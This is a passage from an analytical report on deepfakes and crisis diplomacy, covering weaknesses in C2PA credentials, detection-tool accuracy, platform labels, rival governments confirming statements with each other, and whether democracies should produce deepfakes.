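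Suppose that one in ten videos attributed to a president is fake, that no fake carries the president's signature, and that 10 per cent of the genuine videos reach viewers with the signature intact. A missing signature then raises the chance that a video is fake from 10 per cent to only 11 per cent. If 99 per cent of the genuine videos arrived with the signature intact, a missing signature would raise the chance to 92 per cent.

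*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that missing credentials are grounds for suspicion only if people apply credentials to all content, in a fairly stable and centralised environment without adversaries. International crises do not meet these conditions. A single office could still make a missing signature a reason to doubt a statement attributed to it, by signing every statement it issues and posting the originals on its website. The British government does not yet sign everything. In October 2026, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a trial covering only some content.

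Even if an office signed every statement it issued, the signatures would mainly help embassies and journalists, who know where to find the originals. Governments already have other ways to check a rival's statement. Voters need the signatures most, but they would still see copies without credentials.

Young and colleagues recommend adding an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the image or sound that can survive some copying and lead a checker back to a stored manifest. But a government in a crisis would face advanced attackers such as states, and Young and colleagues expect such attackers to be able to defeat both manifests and watermarks.

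Signing everything would also endanger some witnesses. Masnick describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and collected her name, email address and country when she installed it. Someone filming soldiers in a dictatorship would run a greater risk, but unsigned footage would look suspicious if everyone else signed theirs.

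### Weaknesses in the current standard

The cryptography behind C2PA is sound, but the system built around it has serious flaws. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that approved checking tools need not test whether a certificate has been revoked. Issuers revoke certificates to warn that a key is no longer safe. A photographer had shown that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved tool still reported the image's signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

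Such disagreements would help a leader who wanted to disown a threat by claiming that someone had stolen the key. Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and the tools did not detect the change. A forger could use that flaw to present an old speech as new. Some credentials expire. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's secretary of state passed a check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

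Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. The January 2026 version of the standard included some of their suggestions, but the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns. Two foreign ministries could avoid many of these problems by exchanging public keys in advance and signing plain text, because they would not need a public system that works for every camera and website.

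### What detection software can establish

Detection software looks for traces of AI in the recording itself, so it can examine unsigned footage. It is much less accurate on clips from social media than in the laboratory. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors' accuracy fell from 99 per cent on a standard laboratory collection to 68.2 per cent on real-world deepfakes. It attributes the fall partly to newer methods of forgery and partly to the captions, stickers and filters that people add before posting.

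Commercial tools have similar trouble with video. In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues tested three of them in September 2025 on political videos that had circulated online. The tools were right 45, 75 and 77 per cent of the time. About 82 per cent of the videos were fake, so calling every video fake would have been more accurate than using any of the tools. The best tool for still images was right 94 per cent of the time.

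Overall accuracy can hide how often a detector flags genuine videos as fake. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how many fakes each of 18 detectors caught when it wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of real videos. The 10,000 clips included wartime footage. No detector caught more than 15 per cent of the fakes. One of the best was good at separating fakes from real videos before compression, but was close to guessing after five rounds of the compression that reposting causes. The team made the fakes and simulated the reposting, so the exact figures may not apply to a particular war.

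The best detector in that test scored 14 per cent. If an analyst thinks a clip is equally likely to be real or fake, an alarm from this detector raises the chance that it is fake from 50 to 93 per cent, while a clean result lowers it only to 46 per cent. An alarm would therefore be useful evidence, but a clean result would hardly help a leader prove that a video was genuine.

People judging without software did little better. In the same study, 225 volunteers judged 22 of the clips with about 55 per cent accuracy, and AI specialists did no better than undergraduates. An earlier experiment in CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* found that people were worse at judging recordings in a foreign language, as a rival leader's speeches often are.

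Unreliable detection tools can also add to disbelief in genuine material. Brookings reports that researchers documented open-source investigators using supposed detection tools to deny authentic images during the 2026 war with Iran. Grok's errors about Netanyahu's videos had a similar effect. A government using such software in a crisis should treat the result as one piece of evidence. Gazis and colleagues recommend that military users combine forensic review with provenance checks and verification by commanders.

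### Labels and official rebuttals

A platform can label an AI video without having to detect it if the company that generates the video marks it and the platform reads the mark, but many platforms still fail to do this. Indicator, a news site, posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms in 2025 and found correct labels on 169. When Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 items in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105 images. IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, noted that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's credentials but missed Google's.

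Governments have begun to require companies to mark synthetic media and provide information about where media came from. In January 2026, Young and colleagues listed an EU rule, due to take effect that August, requiring AI companies to add machine-readable marks to synthetic media. California's law was due to require large platforms to show provenance information from 2027 and camera makers to offer a way of recording it from 2028. Masnick reports that the EU rules had led Anthropic to watermark AI-generated text by August 2026.

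These rules are better suited to careless users than to hostile states, which can use tools that add no mark. They also don't cover cheapfakes, which made up most of the false material that fact-checkers found during the fighting between India and Pakistan. Lin and colleagues warn that labelling some content may lead people to trust everything without a label. A fake can also keep affecting people's judgement even after they read a warning.

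Platforms can also punish people who don't disclose their use of AI. X announced that it would suspend users from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of conflict without disclosing it. Brookings points out that enforcement depends on metadata, which users can remove, and on Community Notes, which seldom become visible. During the Iran war, about one note in twelve mentioned AI, but X attached a note to a post only after volunteers had written it and agreed on it.

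A rapid official rebuttal has an advantage over labels and software because a president's staff know what the president said. Zelenskyy used this advantage in 2022 when he replied to a fake surrender video the same day. Rebuttals work less well when a government is denying an atrocity, or when people already doubt the leader's genuine videos.

An attacker may try to block a rebuttal. Young and colleagues warn that someone could overload a checking service just before a time-sensitive disinformation campaign. A government preparing for a crisis therefore needs several ways to publish a denial, including broadcasters and embassies that can work without the service.

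### Confirming statements between rivals

Rival governments can avoid most of these technical problems by asking each other directly whether a statement is genuine. In the illustration with an audience cost of 16, war occurred in 22 per cent of crises when challengers dismissed a quarter of genuine threats as fabrications. If calls to the other side resolved four out of five of these doubts, challengers would dismiss 5 per cent of genuine threats, and war would occur in about 17 per cent of crises.

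The 2008 hoax call to Pakistan's president shows why governments should agree on a channel beforehand, so that each has a number to call back. They could also agree which office speaks for the leader and where it will publish any ultimatum. They would then have little reason to trust a video published elsewhere until that office confirmed it.

A private confirmation also has a weakness, because it is cheap talk. Suppose someone forges an ultimatum from a defender that is unwilling to fight, and the challenger privately asks the defender whether it is real. The defender has a reason to say yes, since the forgery may protect it from attack. If the challenger attacks anyway, the defender can retreat and truthfully tell its public that the ultimatum was fake.

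The challenger can deal with this by asking for public confirmation, live or in a signed text. The defender would then face the full audience cost for retreating, so in the illustration bluffing would not be worthwhile. A defender that lacks resolve would do better to disown the ultimatum or refuse to answer. A private denial is easier to believe, because a resolute government has little reason to disown a threat it wants its rival to take seriously.

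A public appearance with independent witnesses can help when people doubt that a leader is alive or free to speak. Netanyahu appeared with the American ambassador in March 2026, but Iran might not fully trust a witness from a country allied with Israel. A diplomat from a neutral country could meet the leader and report directly to the rival's foreign ministry, so no one would have to trust a video. The same method could show that a captured pilot was alive.

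Witnesses can report only what their hosts let them see. Pakistan took foreign ambassadors to the Line of Control in 2016 to support its denial of an Indian raid, but a tour of selected places could not rule out a raid elsewhere. Meetings with witnesses also take time to arrange, and a leader hiding from air strikes may be unwilling to reveal their location. Governments that want to use witnesses within hours would need to choose acceptable ones before a crisis.

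### Should democracies make deepfakes?

All of these methods depend partly on a government's reputation for telling the truth, which it could damage by making its own deepfakes. *Government Use of Deepfakes* (Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian, March 2024) generally advises democratic governments against using them, because discovery would probably reduce their credibility. An exposed deepfake could also do harm in unrelated crises if it led rivals to dismiss more of the government's genuine threats.

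Byman and colleagues presented five invented scenarios to six people with experience in defence, intelligence, law or technology. In one, a country about to invade its neighbour is preparing fake videos to justify the attack. A democratic government considers releasing its own fake, in which the invader's leader boasts of how easily he fools his people. Another involves discrediting a ruler who is planning genocide. The interviewees all opposed deceiving a government's own citizens but disagreed about which other uses of fakes might be acceptable.

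The main argument for an exception is that a deepfake might prevent a much greater harm. In *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?* (May 2024), Byman and his co-authors suggest that a government might show a single foreign leader a fake video of one of his generals voicing disloyalty, in the hope of stopping an invasion. A small audience makes discovery less likely. But they warn that the leader might purge his officers or invade sooner. They expect fact-checkers, better software or leaks from officials to expose most deepfakes eventually.

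A retired general told Byman and colleagues that a deepfake could be justified if it showed something true that nobody had filmed. A video of an Israeli strike on Tehran's Evin Prison, which holds many political prisoners, illustrates the difficulty with that exception. Israel bombed the prison on 23 June 2025. At 12.05 pm, while the strikes were reportedly still under way, an X account posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison entrance. Several international news outlets republished it as real before BBC Persian identified it as fake.

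*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), an investigation by the research group Citizen Lab, traced the video to a network of more than 50 fake accounts urging Iranians to overthrow their government. The researchers judged that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, was most likely running the network. Their attribution is reasoned but not proven, and it rests mainly on timing, since the operators seemed to know about the strike in advance.

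The strike was real, and Israel's military confirmed it later that day. A video that appears to be the first genuine footage of the aftermath was posted on X one minute after the fake. The deepfake therefore added almost nothing to the evidence, but it gave anyone who wanted to dismiss the genuine footage a reason to do so. It also failed in its apparent purpose, because people in Tehran did not go to the prison to free the inmates as the network had urged.

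Openly manipulated images may damage credibility too. Poynter wrote that earlier posts altered with AI had made a photograph of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro on Truth Social, President Trump's social network, hard to believe. This is one outlet's impression, not a measure of how many people doubted the picture, but it describes the harm that Byman and his co-authors feared.

They want an interagency group led by the White House to review any proposed deepfake, with someone from outside government to represent the public. An earlier paper by Byman and others (Brookings, 2023) also proposed a code of conduct for the United States and its allies. No democratic government seems to have publicly adopted such a code or promised not to use deepfakes against its rivals. Britain's trial of content credentials is more limited, since it concerns how the government marks its own material.
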